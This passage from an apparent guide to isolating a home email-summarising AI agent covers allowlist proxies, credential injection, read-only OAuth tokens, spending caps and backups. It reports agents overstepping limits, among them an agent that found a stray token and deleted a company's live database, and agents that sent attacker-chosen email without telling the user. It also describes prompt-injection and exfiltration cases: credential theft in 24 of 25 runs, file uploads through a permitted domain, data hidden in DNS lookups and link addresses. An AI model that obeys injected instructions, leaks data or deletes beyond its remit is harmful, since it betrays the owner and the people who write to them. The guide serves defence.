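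Name lookups need the same treatment. A lookup usually passes from server to server until it reaches one run by the domain's owner, so the name can carry data to that owner even if no connection follows. Rule 2 in the router's table allows lookups, which the router forwards to the internet. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described an agent reaching an outside chatbot from a training sandbox, along a path the network filter didn't cover.

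The remedy is to make the proxy the agent's only route out. Docker sends all TCP traffic from its sandboxes, which includes ordinary web and mail connections, through a proxy on the host. It turns off UDP by default, blocks the messages that `ping` uses, and applies the network rules to name lookups too. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs commands in a network namespace with no connection to the owner's network. The microVM in Tracekit Box has no network card, only a private channel to the host. In all these designs, a program that ignores the proxy setting fails to connect.

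The owner of the spare laptop can get a similar result with Squid, a long-established free proxy. The file below, saved as `/srv/proxy/squid.conf`, permits encrypted connections to the four names and refuses everything else:

```
http_port 3128
acl services dstdomain -n api.anthropic.com gmail.googleapis.com www.googleapis.com oauth2.googleapis.com
acl tunnels method CONNECT
acl https port 443
http_access allow tunnels https services
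http_access deny all
```

The `-n` matters because without it, Squid may accept a numeric address after asking which name belongs to it, and the owner of the address controls the answer. These commands then create a network with no route to the internet, start the proxy, and connect the proxy to that network:

```
docker network create --internal agent-net
docker run --detach --name proxy \
  --volume /srv/proxy/squid.conf:/etc/squid/squid.conf:ro \
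  ubuntu/squid
docker network connect agent-net proxy
```

The mail agent's own `docker run` command needs two more options before the image name:

```
  --network agent-net \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 \
```

An agent written for Node.js may also need `--env NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`, which works in Node.js 24 and later. Docker should be up to date, since releases before March 2024 could forward name lookups from an internal network. The container can still reach services on the laptop that listen on all of the laptop's addresses, such as remote login, so these need a strong key or a firewall rule.

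Finding the right domains to allow takes some trial and error. The University of Cambridge starts its programmers' sandboxes with a restrictive list, reads the log of blocked requests, and allows a domain if the project needs it. The owner can do the same with a test mailbox. Using real mail is riskier, because a blocked domain in the log might be one that an email told the agent to contact. For the same reason, the owner shouldn't ask the agent which domains to add.

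### Credentials sent out in 24 of 25 runs

Filtering outbound traffic by destination can stop attacks like the one in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, a pasted prompt asked Claude to read the file that holds keys for Amazon's cloud services, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

The result shows that the one success wasn't a fluke, but it isn't a general success rate for such attacks, because all 25 runs used the same prompt. Anthropic's explanation is that the safeguards in its model depend on what the user seems to want, and here the user had supplied the instruction. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script.

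The Squid proxy would refuse the connection to the outside address in the exercise, even if the owner had pasted the prompt in good faith, because that address would not be among the mail agent's four permitted names.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Staff posted it in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Someone who forwards a malicious email to themselves for safekeeping makes a similar mistake, because their agent will read it again.

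### Files sent out through an approved domain

In another case, the destination was on the allowlist. Claude Cowork lets the code in its virtual machine contact only certain domains, and one of these was `api.anthropic.com`. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company PromptArmor with finding a way to get files out through that domain.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination's name was permitted.

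Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. The company had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but permission to contact `api.anthropic.com` also allowed the agent to upload files to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a decrypting proxy that accepts a request to its service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks headers, the labelled fields at the start of a web request, that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to its servers as one from any other customer. That reason is sensible, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could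 presumably interfere with the proxy, so this design seems weaker than running the same check on the host.

The mail agent's four names grant more than they appear to:

- `api.anthropic.com` accepts file uploads as well as questions to the model.
- `gmail.googleapis.com` can send mail as well as read it, and it accepts a token for any Gmail account, including an attacker's.
- `www.googleapis.com` provides the calendar, but also Google Drive, where an agent with someone else's token could store files.

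A wildcard entry is riskier than a single domain because it can allow traffic to many services. Docker points out that `*.googleapis.com`, one of its default entries, covers many services besides AI, and advises users to remove entries they don't need. If the owner wants the summary by Telegram, the list must include `api.telegram.org`, and anyone who has created a Telegram bot can receive messages through that domain. Saving the summary in the shared folder makes that entry unnecessary.

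Some permitted services also pass data on to other sites. Ghosh gives the example of a server that supplies code libraries for the programming language Go. The server fetches code from whatever site the request names, so an agent could use it to send data to a site of its choosing. A permitted service may also have flaws of its own. In an OpenAI test environment, the only service agents could use was the part that failed.

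The owner can reduce these grants without a decrypting proxy by putting a gateway in front of the model. Anthropic's setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` makes Claude Code send its model requests to a local program instead of directly to Anthropic, and many other agents have a similar setting. The gateway receives the requests in readable form, so the owner doesn't need to install a certificate. If the gateway forwards only model requests and the owner removes `api.anthropic.com` from Squid's list, the agent can no longer upload files there with anybody's key. Like Squid, the gateway needs a connection to both networks.

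### Keys the agent never holds

The gateway can also hold the owner's key. With this method, called credential injection, the agent has a placeholder, and a proxy outside its reach adds the real key to requests for one destination.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how its sandboxes keep real keys from the agent. The owner runs `sbx secret set anthropic` on the host and types in the key, which goes into the operating system's protected store. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`, which is useless to anyone the agent sends it to. When the agent contacts the model, a proxy recognises the domain, replaces the authentication header with one that contains the real key, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The proxy doesn't add keys to unencrypted requests.

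Replacing the header would also help in an attack like the one on Cowork, because a proxy that overwrites the attacker's key with the owner's would send the stolen files to the owner's account. This works only if the proxy controls every header that the service accepts as a login, so it is more a helpful side effect than a reliable defence.

For other services, Docker generates a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in chosen headers and for chosen domains. The proxy also masks the key in replies, because a service might repeat it, for example in an error message. It recognises several common encodings of the key but can miss one that the service has split into pieces. It also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous connections.

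By default, Docker saves the keys on a Linux machine without a password store in an ordinary file that only the owner's account and the administrator can read. It also turns on SSH agent forwarding by default for some sandboxes, so programs in those sandboxes can log in with the owner's SSH keys but can't copy the keys.

### How well tested is Tracekit Box?

Tracekit Box combines most of these measures. The owner ties each key to exact domain names and one header. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in that header on requests to those domains, and blocks both the placeholder and the key anywhere else in traffic it can read. A separate program, the signer, approves each connection and adds it to a signed record, so that later changes to the record can be detected.

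Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download and start the system. In one, a test server received the real key while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, and the signer ruled on 39 connections. The proxy held one of these for approval and refused it because nobody answered. The proxy also refused an attempt to reach a cloud server's internal address before the signer was involved.

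These checks cover one typical case each. To look for unusual cases, Ghosh used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd or malformed input. Fifteen such tests found nine bugs, six of them in the proxy, and all nine have since been fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record showed the correct one.

That bug is a good reason not to write a custom proxy. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the Cowork leak, in which the company's custom proxy failed but the virtual machine did not. Squid is less capable than either custom proxy, but many more people have had time to find its faults.

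Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to escape from Tracekit Box, or measured how much the checks slow an agent down. The system controls which services an agent may contact but not what it sends them, so it would not by itself prevent an upload to the wrong account at a permitted service.

The paper's comparison table also understates what competing tools can do. It shows no way to keep keys out of the sandbox in E2B, a cloud service for running agents, or in Anthropic's sandbox software. But E2B documents a proxy that adds stored keys outside the sandbox, and Claude Code, which uses Anthropic's sandbox software, can replace keys with placeholders if the user turns on decryption. OpenClaw also uses placeholders for model keys on connections that support them. An owner who already uses one of these tools may therefore be able to use credential injection without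 installing anything new.

### Spending caps

A key can cost the owner money even if it never leaves the laptop. A faulty agent might repeat a failed step all night, and a hijacked one might use the model for someone else's work. The proxy would allow both, because every request goes to a permitted service with a valid key.

The owner should create a separate key for the agent and cap what it can spend. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists monthly hard limits for an organisation, a project or a single key. A limit on the agent's key is best here because it stops the agent without affecting the owner's other use of the account.

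At OpenAI, a "spend alert" sends a notification but lets requests continue, so an alert sent overnight may do little to limit spending before someone reads it. A "hard spend limit" makes further requests fail, but it takes a moment to apply, so the bill can go slightly over. Where a provider has no hard limit, prepaid credit with automatic top-up turned off has much the same effect.

A week of normal use is enough to estimate the monthly cost, and a spending cap of two or three times that estimate leaves room for busy days. An agent stuck in a loop can still use up a monthly cap in one night, after which it stops until the next month or until the owner raises the cap. A gateway such as LiteLLM can hold the API key and limit how fast the agent makes requests, which would slow the loop long before it reached the cap.

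## Read-only access to email and calendar

The proxy lets the mail agent contact `gmail.googleapis.com`, where a program can read, send and delete mail. The agent's token determines which of these actions it can take. With read-only access, the token permits only reading, and the mail provider refuses every other request.

### A limit that the provider enforces

The owner could instead write "never send email" in the agent's standing instructions. The model would usually comply, but it receives that instruction in the same input as strangers' emails, and a prompt injection can override it. A "read-only" switch in the mail tool is more reliable because the tool is ordinary software that doesn't follow instructions in emails. But an agent that can run commands may be able to copy the access token from the tool's settings and use it to contact the provider directly.

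A read-only token remains read-only in both cases. If a hijacked agent tries to forward an invoice through Gmail, Google's server checks the rights attached to the token, finds that they don't include sending, and returns an error. The check runs on Google's computers, where neither the agent nor anyone who has taken over the laptop can change it. These rights are called scopes. In Google's example, a token issued for the calendar doesn't give access to the owner's contacts.

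### Granting, renewing and revoking a token

Google and Microsoft both use OAuth 2.0, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. At Google, it works like this:

1. The mail tool opens a Google page in the owner's browser and passes along a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The owner signs in, and Google shows the requested permissions. The owner can agree or refuse.
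3. Google gives the tool an access token, usually a refresh token as well, and a list of the scopes that the owner granted.
4. The tool includes the access token in each request for mail.
5. When the access token expires, the tool uses the refresh token to get a new one.

Microsoft's access tokens expire after about an hour, according to *Outlook Semantic MCP*, Unique's documentation for a mail connector. The refresh token lasts much longer, so it matters more to protect. Like the key to the model, it is safer outside the container. A program gets a refresh token from Microsoft by asking for a permission called `offline_access`. Microsoft says this permission, which sounds alarming on a consent screen, adds no rights beyond those the owner has already granted.

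If the owner signs in through the laptop's browser during the second step, the browser stays signed in afterwards, and that session has all of the owner's permissions. It is better to approve the access on the everyday computer and copy the token to the laptop, if the mail tool allows it. Otherwise, the owner can sign in through a private window on the laptop and close it straight afterwards.

The owner can revoke access by removing the app on the account's security page. Nango, a company whose software connects apps to other services, says this invalidates the app's Google tokens at once. A Google refresh token also stops working after six months without use, and one that includes Gmail rights stops working when the owner resets the account's password. A token for the calendar alone presumably survives a password reset, so removing the app is more reliable than resetting the password.

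### Rights at Google and Microsoft

The table gives the names that appear in each company's documentation, without the web-address prefix that Google puts before most of them.

| Access | Google | Microsoft | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mail | `mail.google.com` | `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` | Read, write, send and delete |
| Read-only mail | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` | Read every message |
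| Headers only | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` | See senders, subjects and dates, but not the text |
| Read-only calendar | `calendar.readonly` | `Calendars.Read` | See events with their titles, guests and descriptions |
| Free/busy times | `calendar.freebusy` | None; `Calendars.ReadBasic` is closest | See when the owner is free |

Read-only access to Gmail covers the whole mailbox and its settings. Google offers no permission limited to one folder or to the past week, so an agent that summarises thirty new messages can also search ten years of old ones.

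An agent that can read only email headers can report who has written, but it can't summarize the messages. It can still see subject lines, where some services put login codes and a stranger can put instructions for the agent.

Free/busy times suit the mail agent well because it can propose a meeting on Tuesday at three without learning that the owner is at the dentist at four. They also contain no text written by strangers. Someone can still send an invitation that makes an hour look busy, but the agent never reads the description, so an instruction hidden there has no effect.

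Microsoft has no equivalent. *Changes to Free/Busy Access*, from the documentation of the calendar service Cronofy, lists `Calendars.ReadBasic` for this purpose. This permission excludes each event's body and attachments, but apparently not its title. Microsoft marks `Calendars.Read` as available on personal accounts but doesn't mark `Calendars.ReadBasic` that way, so a home user may have to grant the broader permission.

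Calendar access can also expose other household members' events. According to Google, the `calendar.readonly` permission covers every calendar the owner can open, which would include one shared by a partner, while `calendar.events.owned.readonly` covers only the owner's own calendars. Microsoft uses separate permissions ending in `.Shared` for other people's calendars, and the owner should decline these.

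If an owner later wants the agent to draft replies, the available permissions differ between Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` lets a program create drafts and delete messages but not send anything. Google's `gmail.compose` allows both drafting and sending, and Google has no general permission for drafting alone. A Gmail user can instead have the agent include a suggested reply in its summary, then copy the reply into a message themselves.

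### When the tool asks for too much

A mail tool may not offer a read-only login. In a forum thread called *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation program n8n had limited their Google project to read-only scopes but could sign in only by granting full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login also requests permission to modify and compose mail. The solution was a custom login that listed only the read-only scope.

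A Gmail user can make such a login for many tools:

1. Register a project in Google's API Console, set the user type to "External", and add your own address as a test user.
2. Turn on the Gmail and Calendar services for the project, and create a credential for a desktop app.
3. Enter the credential in the mail tool and request only `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.freebusy`.
4. Sign in, and read the permissions on the consent screen before agreeing. If the screen mentions sending, composing or deleting, cancel.

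Google may warn that the app is unverified. Google's *Authorization Errors* says people can bypass this warning for personal use. Doing so is reasonable for an app the owner has just registered, but a bad idea for an unfamiliar app that a website or email suggests.

While the project's status is "Testing", its refresh tokens for mail and calendar expire after seven days. This is annoying for daily use but helpful in a one-week trial, because access ends even if the owner forgets to revoke it. Changing the status to "Production" removes the limit.

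### App passwords and older mail programs

An app password is a long password that the provider generates for a program that can't use the normal sign-in page. Some guides recommend one for agents because it takes two minutes to set up. Google's app passwords can't be limited to chosen scopes, such as read-only access, so a program that has one can read, send and delete mail.

Part of the problem is the older mail protocols, IMAP and POP3 for fetching mail and SMTP for sending it. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires full mail access for any use of these protocols, so a tool that connects through IMAP needs full access even if it uses OAuth. A user called Tsutsumi reported on Google's cloud forum that their connection failed with every scope except the full one.

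The owner can allow the laptop to contact only the IMAP server, which is used for reading mail, but this is a weaker limit than a read-only token. The agent can still delete messages over IMAP, and someone who steals the password can send mail from another computer.

Microsoft stopped accepting plain passwords from mail programs for Exchange Online, its business mail service, in October 2022, according to Nylas' *Microsoft OAuth scopes for email and calendar*. People who use a small mail provider may still have no alternative to a password. They can forward selected messages to a separate mailbox for the agent, without giving it the password to their main one.

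### What a read-only agent can still do

An agent with read-only access can't send a message in the owner's name, empty the inbox or accept an invitation. It also can't create a filter that forwards future mail to an outsider. Intruders like such filters because they keep working after the intruders have lost access.

It can still read everything. Most mailboxes hold medical letters, payslips, quarrels and scans of passports.

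Password-reset links and login codes are a more urgent problem because an agent that can read them in one account can use them to take control of another. Suppose an attacker enters the owner's email address on a shop's "forgot password" page, and the shop emails the owner a reset link. A hijacked agent that can read the email and pass on the link gives the attacker control of the shop account. An agent with open internet access might instead open the link and choose a new password itself.

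How likely an attacker is to get a working login code or reset link through the agent depends on when the agent runs. Login codes often expire within minutes, so an agent that reads mail once a day will mostly find expired ones. Reset links tend to last longer, and an attacker who knows the agent runs at seven o'clock can request one at five to seven. An agent that watches the inbox continuously is far more useful to an attacker.

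The owner can reduce this risk outside the agent's setup by replacing emailed codes with an authenticator app or a passkey, which is a login key stored on a device. The bank, the password manager and the mail account itself should use a recovery address that the agent can't read.

Read-only access reduces what the agent can do when it obeys a stranger's instructions, but does nothing to stop it from obeying them.

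### The lethal trifecta

Kasimir Schulz described OpenClaw using the phrase "lethal trifecta", which comes from Simon Willison. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. A mailbox with permission to send meets all three conditions by itself. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward the owner's password resets and then delete them. A read-only token would block both actions.

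A read-only token wouldn't remove the third condition, the ability to send data out, though. Willison considers the ways to do this almost limitless. An agent can leak data by calling an online service, loading an image whose address contains the data, or giving the user a link to click. Oliveira likewise notes in *Running a Bot on Your Computer* that removing the mail connector closes one route, but a command line or an open network provides another. The read-only token therefore needs to be combined with the outbound limits.

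Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that figure a failing grade in web application security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions at once. The spare laptop can come close to following this advice because it needs very little outside communication.

### One malicious email on two networks

Suppose the email with the hidden instruction about the invoices arrives on Monday night, and the model obeys it on Tuesday morning.

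On the first network, the agent has a read-only token and open internet access. It tries to email the invoices to the stranger, but Gmail blocks the message. It can still search the mailbox, so it finds the last ten invoices, including several from last year, and uploads them to a website named in the email. The router and the proxy allow the connection because the owner has permitted every destination. The summary appears at the usual time and may not mention any of this. Anthropic points out that the log of such a theft shows only a successful, authorised request.

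On the second network, the agent can contact only the model provider, so it can't fetch mail. Instead, a small program on the laptop, outside the container, uses the read-only token to download the day's messages into the shared folder, along with a list of the week's free hours. The agent never has the token. When the model follows the instructions in the email, the agent finds only the invoices that arrived that day, and the proxy blocks the connection to the website. The agent could still upload those invoices to an attacker's account at the model provider, unless the owner has put a gateway in front of the model.

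If the proxy also allows the Gmail and calendar addresses, the agent can search old mail again. It can't send mail with the owner's token, but the malicious email could supply a token for the attacker's own Gmail account, and the proxy would let that traffic through.

Even on the second network, the attacker can influence the summary. The agent could leave out a message, report that a meeting has moved, or pass on new bank details as if they came from a supplier the owner knows. It could ask the owner to "reconnect" the mailbox through a link that requests more rights. A link's address can also contain a line of private mail, which the attacker receives when the owner clicks. The owner would probably click it on their everyday computer, where none of the limits apply.

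The owner should therefore read the summary as plain text in a program that doesn't load images, and check the original message before paying, signing in or changing an appointment. The agent may also have copied a malicious instruction from the email into its saved notes, and Anthropic warns that an agent reloads such text every time it starts.

### How often injection through mail succeeds

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a setup close to the one in the example. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a real Gmail account created for the test, and tried 50 malicious emails against each of five models. The emails combined ten ways of presenting an instruction with five harmful goals, such as sending a summary of the inbox to an outsider. A model judged the results, and the researchers also checked for real effects such as outgoing mail.

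| Model | Successful email attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% |

The 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 is one success in 50, so the exact order of the models means little. Several of the models also have newer versions. The limits on the spare laptop would obstruct all five goals, which involved sending mail, moving cryptocurrency, switching off the firewall or running a downloaded program. None of the goals was to produce a false summary, the harm that is still possible under those limits.

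Group chat messages were much more dangerous than email. Attacks through them succeeded in all 15 cases against every model, at least partly because OpenClaw passed group messages to the model in the same role as the owner's instructions. An agent that delivers its summary to a family group chat would be exposed to these attacks.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher success rates for attacks designed for email. The attacker knew only the victim's email address. In 480 controlled trials, 353 attacks (73.5%) succeeded, compared with 4.6% to 8.1% for older general-purpose methods. The new messages disguised the harmful action as routine mailbox upkeep, so it didn't look like an order that conflicted with the owner's request. The researchers also hijacked all 63 real email-agent applications they tested, in fewer than two attempts on average.

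The low rates for older methods are close to most of those in *LivePI*, which also used general techniques. The two studies used different software and models, so the comparison is inexact. But they suggest that a careless attacker succeeds a few per cent of the time, and that an owner should plan for a much higher rate.

Wu and colleagues support read-only access more directly, stating that the permissions granted to the agent limit the impact of an attack. About 90% of the applications acted without asking the user to confirm. The other six asked before sensitive operations, which reduced the damage but didn't prevent false output, because an attack can cause that without changing the mailbox.

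Injection through a calendar works similarly. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The agent looks up the event, sends an email that the attacker wanted, and answers the question without mentioning the email. In a second example, a different model tells the user that it has sent a message. Only the second user has a chance of noticing, so a normal-looking answer is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. If the agent had been able to see only free/busy times and had no permission to send, it could not have read the text of the event or sent the email from the owner's account.

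Choosing a more capable model does not reliably prevent prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. All the models were vulnerable, and their resistance depended more on model family and training than on general ability.

### Four ways to give the agent mail

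In an October 2026 guide to running agents in a sandbox, NVIDIA tells readers never to connect real accounts and to create test accounts with minimal permissions instead. This is sound advice for a first trial, but someone who wants a daily summary of their own mail will eventually have to give the agent some of it.

| Arrangement | Privacy | Realism | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test account with invented mail | Exposes nobody | Low | An hour or two of writing |
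| Filter to the agent's own mailbox | Exposes only the chosen messages | High for those messages | A second account and a filter to maintain |
| One-time export | Exposes only the exported messages | High, but soon out of date | A few minutes each time |
| Read-only token to the real account | Exposes the whole mailbox | Complete | Low if the tool offers it, otherwise an evening |

**A test account with invented mail** suits the first week, when the owner doesn't yet know what the agent does. Anthropic advises running unreviewed tools against fake data first. About thirty messages are enough, and they should include awkward ones, such as a meeting that moves twice or a friend who suggests "the usual place". Wu and colleagues filled their victim's mailbox with made-up bills and contacts. Invented mail is tidier than real mail, so an agent that handles it well may do worse with a thread of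 forty replies.

**A filter that forwards chosen messages** suits daily use. The owner creates a mailbox for the agent and sets the real account to forward mail from certain people. In Gmail, the filter's search might be:

```
from:(anna@example.com OR office@school.example) -subject:(code OR password OR verify)
```

The list of senders provides most of the protection because it leaves out shops and banks, and with them nearly all reset links. The excluded words catch only the obvious cases. The agent can't read old mail because the filter forwards only new messages. An attacker can still send the agent a message by breaking into Anna's account or learning the agent's address, so the owner should choose an address that is hard to guess. The agent's token for this mailbox should also be read-only, since permission to send would let a hijacked agent leak data. For the calendar, the owner can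 share only free/busy times with the agent's account.

**A one-time export** suits someone who wants to test the agent on real mail before setting up anything permanent. The owner saves a week of messages to the shared folder and deletes the sensitive ones from that folder. The agent gets no token, so it can't reach anything that arrives later, and most login codes in the export have expired. This works offline with a model on the laptop. Exporting the entire mailbox, which is the default option, would lose most of the benefit.

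**A read-only token to the real account** suits an owner who needs summaries of everything, including mail from new senders. Its main drawback is that the agent can also read old mail and password reset links. A program that runs outside the container and downloads one day's messages reduces that risk considerably, but someone has to write or find it.

The best plan for the owner of the spare laptop is probably to test the agent on invented mail for a week, then set up a filter that forwards real mail to it. The agent's summary may miss an unexpected message, which is a nuisance, but the owner can still find the message in the inbox. If the filter misses too much, the owner can switch to the read-only token with the separate download program.

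### The senders' data

Mail contains other people's information as well as the owner's. A friend who writes about a divorce, or a teacher who writes about a pupil, has not agreed to share that information with an agent or the company that runs its model. Read-only tokens and allowlists don't prevent this sharing, because the agent sends the text to the model provider as part of its normal work.

Only invented mail fully protects the privacy of people who write to the owner. With a filter or an export, the owner can leave out people who would object and ask the few who write most often for permission. Work mail should stay out unless the employer has agreed, even if it arrives in a personal account. The owner can also check how long the model provider keeps the text and whether it trains on it, and opt out of training where possible. Running the model on the laptop avoids sending the mail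 to a provider.

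## Snapshots and backups

A read-only token keeps the agent from deleting the owner's mail, but the agent can still damage anything it can write to. On the spare laptop, that means the shared folder `/srv/agent/work`, which holds the agent's notes, settings and summaries. The owner needs a way to restore that folder, and occasionally the whole laptop, without also restoring whatever caused the problem.

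### What each kind of copy restores

A snapshot is a saved state of a disk or VM that the owner can restore. A backup is a copy of data kept apart from the system it came from. A clean base image is a copy of the system made before the agent first runs, with the software installed but no mail, notes or tokens.

| Copy | What it restores | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base image | A working system that has never read a stranger's email | Loss of the disk that holds it; it also goes out of date as security fixes appear |
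| Snapshot | Everything in the folder or on the disk at that moment, including any fault | Failure, theft or erasure of the same disk, or anyone with administrator rights on the laptop |
| Backup | Chosen files or the whole system, even on new hardware | Anyone whose credential can delete or overwrite it; loss of its encryption key |

Many agents also have their own undo feature, which restores less than people may expect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore an agent's state. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can copy a project's files before changing them, but it skips files over 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 copies per project. Cline, a programming agent, can restore the files while keeping the conversation, which can be dangerous. For example, an agent might remove malware from a project, scan the files and record that they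 passed. If the user then restores the infected files but keeps the conversation, the agent will treat them as clean.

### How copy-on-write snapshots work

A snapshot can be almost instantaneous because it copies no files at first. In Btrfs, a Linux file system, the snapshot and the original start out sharing all their blocks, as BTRFS's *Subvolumes* explains. If the agent's notes fill three blocks of the disk, A, B and C, the snapshot is a second list that points to those same blocks.

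Suppose the file system takes a snapshot of an agent's notes, which fill blocks A, B and C. When the agent later edits the text in B, the file system writes the new version to a free block, D, and leaves B unchanged. The live notes now consist of A, D and C, while the snapshot still consists of A, B and C. This method, called copy-on-write, uses four blocks where two full copies would need six.

If the agent deletes its notes, the snapshot still has them. But A and C are stored only once, so damage to either ruins both versions. If the laptop is stolen, both versions are lost. A snapshot outside the container does protect the notes from an agent confined inside it, so Btrfs's developers are slightly too harsh for this case when they write that snapshots "do not in themselves make your data any safer". The snapshot doesn't protect the notes from an agent that escapes, or from a failed disk.

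After a snapshot, VM software often leaves the original disk file untouched and writes later changes to a second file. Broadcom's *Best practices for using VMware snapshots in the vSphere environment* warns that the second file can't restore the machine without the first. It also advises against using a single snapshot for more than 72 hours, because the file of changes keeps growing.

### The PocketOS deletion

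In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided it was reasonable to delete a volume, the storage attached to a service. It found a Railway token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately.

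PocketOS had backups, but the latest ones were on the same volume as its data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, said the newest copy he could recover was three months old. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, from Railway's documentation, describes Railway's volume backups as copy-on-write snapshots and warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway had published the same warning before the incident, but Crane said he hadn't known about it.

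Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. He doesn't explain which copy the recovery used. Either way, PocketOS got its data back only because Railway, its hosting company, had a copy that the agent's token couldn't destroy. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion and has added a delay for backups too.

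Dropbox similarly keeps deleted files for a limited time, so people at home who sync a folder can recover their files if they notice the loss soon enough. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Claude had deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the files were recovered through Dropbox.

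### A routine for the mail agent

A disposable laptop should hold nothing its owner would miss, so snapshots and backups mainly save time for the mail agent. They are essential for an agent that edits real documents.

1. Build a clean image. Install and update the software, check that the container starts, and connect no accounts. The image should contain no tokens, since anyone who obtained a copy would have them too.
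2. Save it elsewhere. If the router lets the everyday computer log in to the laptop over SSH, this command in a Mac or Linux terminal copies the image across:

   ```
   ssh owner@192.168.50.10 'docker save agent-image | gzip' > agent-day0.tar.gz
   ```

   The file doesn't include the `docker run` command or the proxy's settings, so save those beside it as text.
3. Take a snapshot before each experiment, such as a new skill or a change of model. Stop the agent first, so that it isn't halfway through writing a file. If the laptop uses Btrfs and `/srv/agent/work` is a subvolume, a part of the file system that can have its own snapshots, the commands are:

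   ```
   docker stop mail-agent
   sudo btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /srv/agent/work /srv/snapshots/before-new-skill
   ```

   On other file systems, `sudo cp -a` makes a full copy, which takes only a moment for a folder of notes. The container can't see `/srv/snapshots`.
4. Fetch the agent's output every day. The everyday computer copies the work folder into a new folder named after the date:

   ```
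   rsync -rt reader@192.168.50.10:/srv/agent/work/ ~/agent-copies/$(date +%F)/
   ```

The `reader` account on the laptop can read the work folder but not change it. With these options, rsync skips symbolic links, reports an error for any file that the agent has marked as private, and continues with the rest. The fifth step is to practise a restore by deleting the container and the image from the laptop, loading the saved copy with `ssh owner@192.168.50.10 docker load < agent-day0.tar.gz`, and running the agent on invented mail.

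Railway recommends recording how long a practice restore took and how old the copy was, because any work done since the copy was made would be lost in a real failure. A practice restore can also reveal a missing settings file before an attack happens.

### Why another machine should fetch the copies

The laptop could instead send its own copies to the everyday computer. The free backup program BorgBackup normally works this way. But the laptop would need a credential for the everyday computer and an exception in the router's rules. Someone who took over the laptop could use both to overwrite good copies or to attack the computer that holds them.

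When the everyday computer fetches the files, it keeps the credential and starts the connection. BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* warns that this gives the fetching machine power over the machine it fetches from, at least when it logs in as administrator. That is appropriate here because the owner trusts the everyday computer more than the agent's laptop, and the `reader` account also limits that power. The fetched files are still untrusted, so the owner should open them only as plain text.

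If a rented server has to send its copies out, its credential should let it add copies but not delete them. BorgBackup's instructions for an untrusted machine give the machine "append-only" access and leave deletion to the backup server or a more trusted computer. A credential for the whole backup account would remove this protection, as PocketOS found with a token that nobody had meant the agent to use.

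An attacker who can't delete backups may still be able to replace them with bad ones. If the backup program keeps only the last ten copies, ten corrupted copies in one hour replace every good one. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed period rather than a fixed number of copies, such as a month for daily copies and a year for monthly ones. The NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* adds that at least one copy should be disconnected at any given time. At home, an external drive that the owner plugs into the everyday computer once a week is enough.

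*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested backups on Linux, stored where the agent's account couldn't write. It assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. The backups survived the agent's attempts to destroy them and repaired every corruption tested, but somebody still had to know which copy was safe to restore.

### A fault that comes back with the restore

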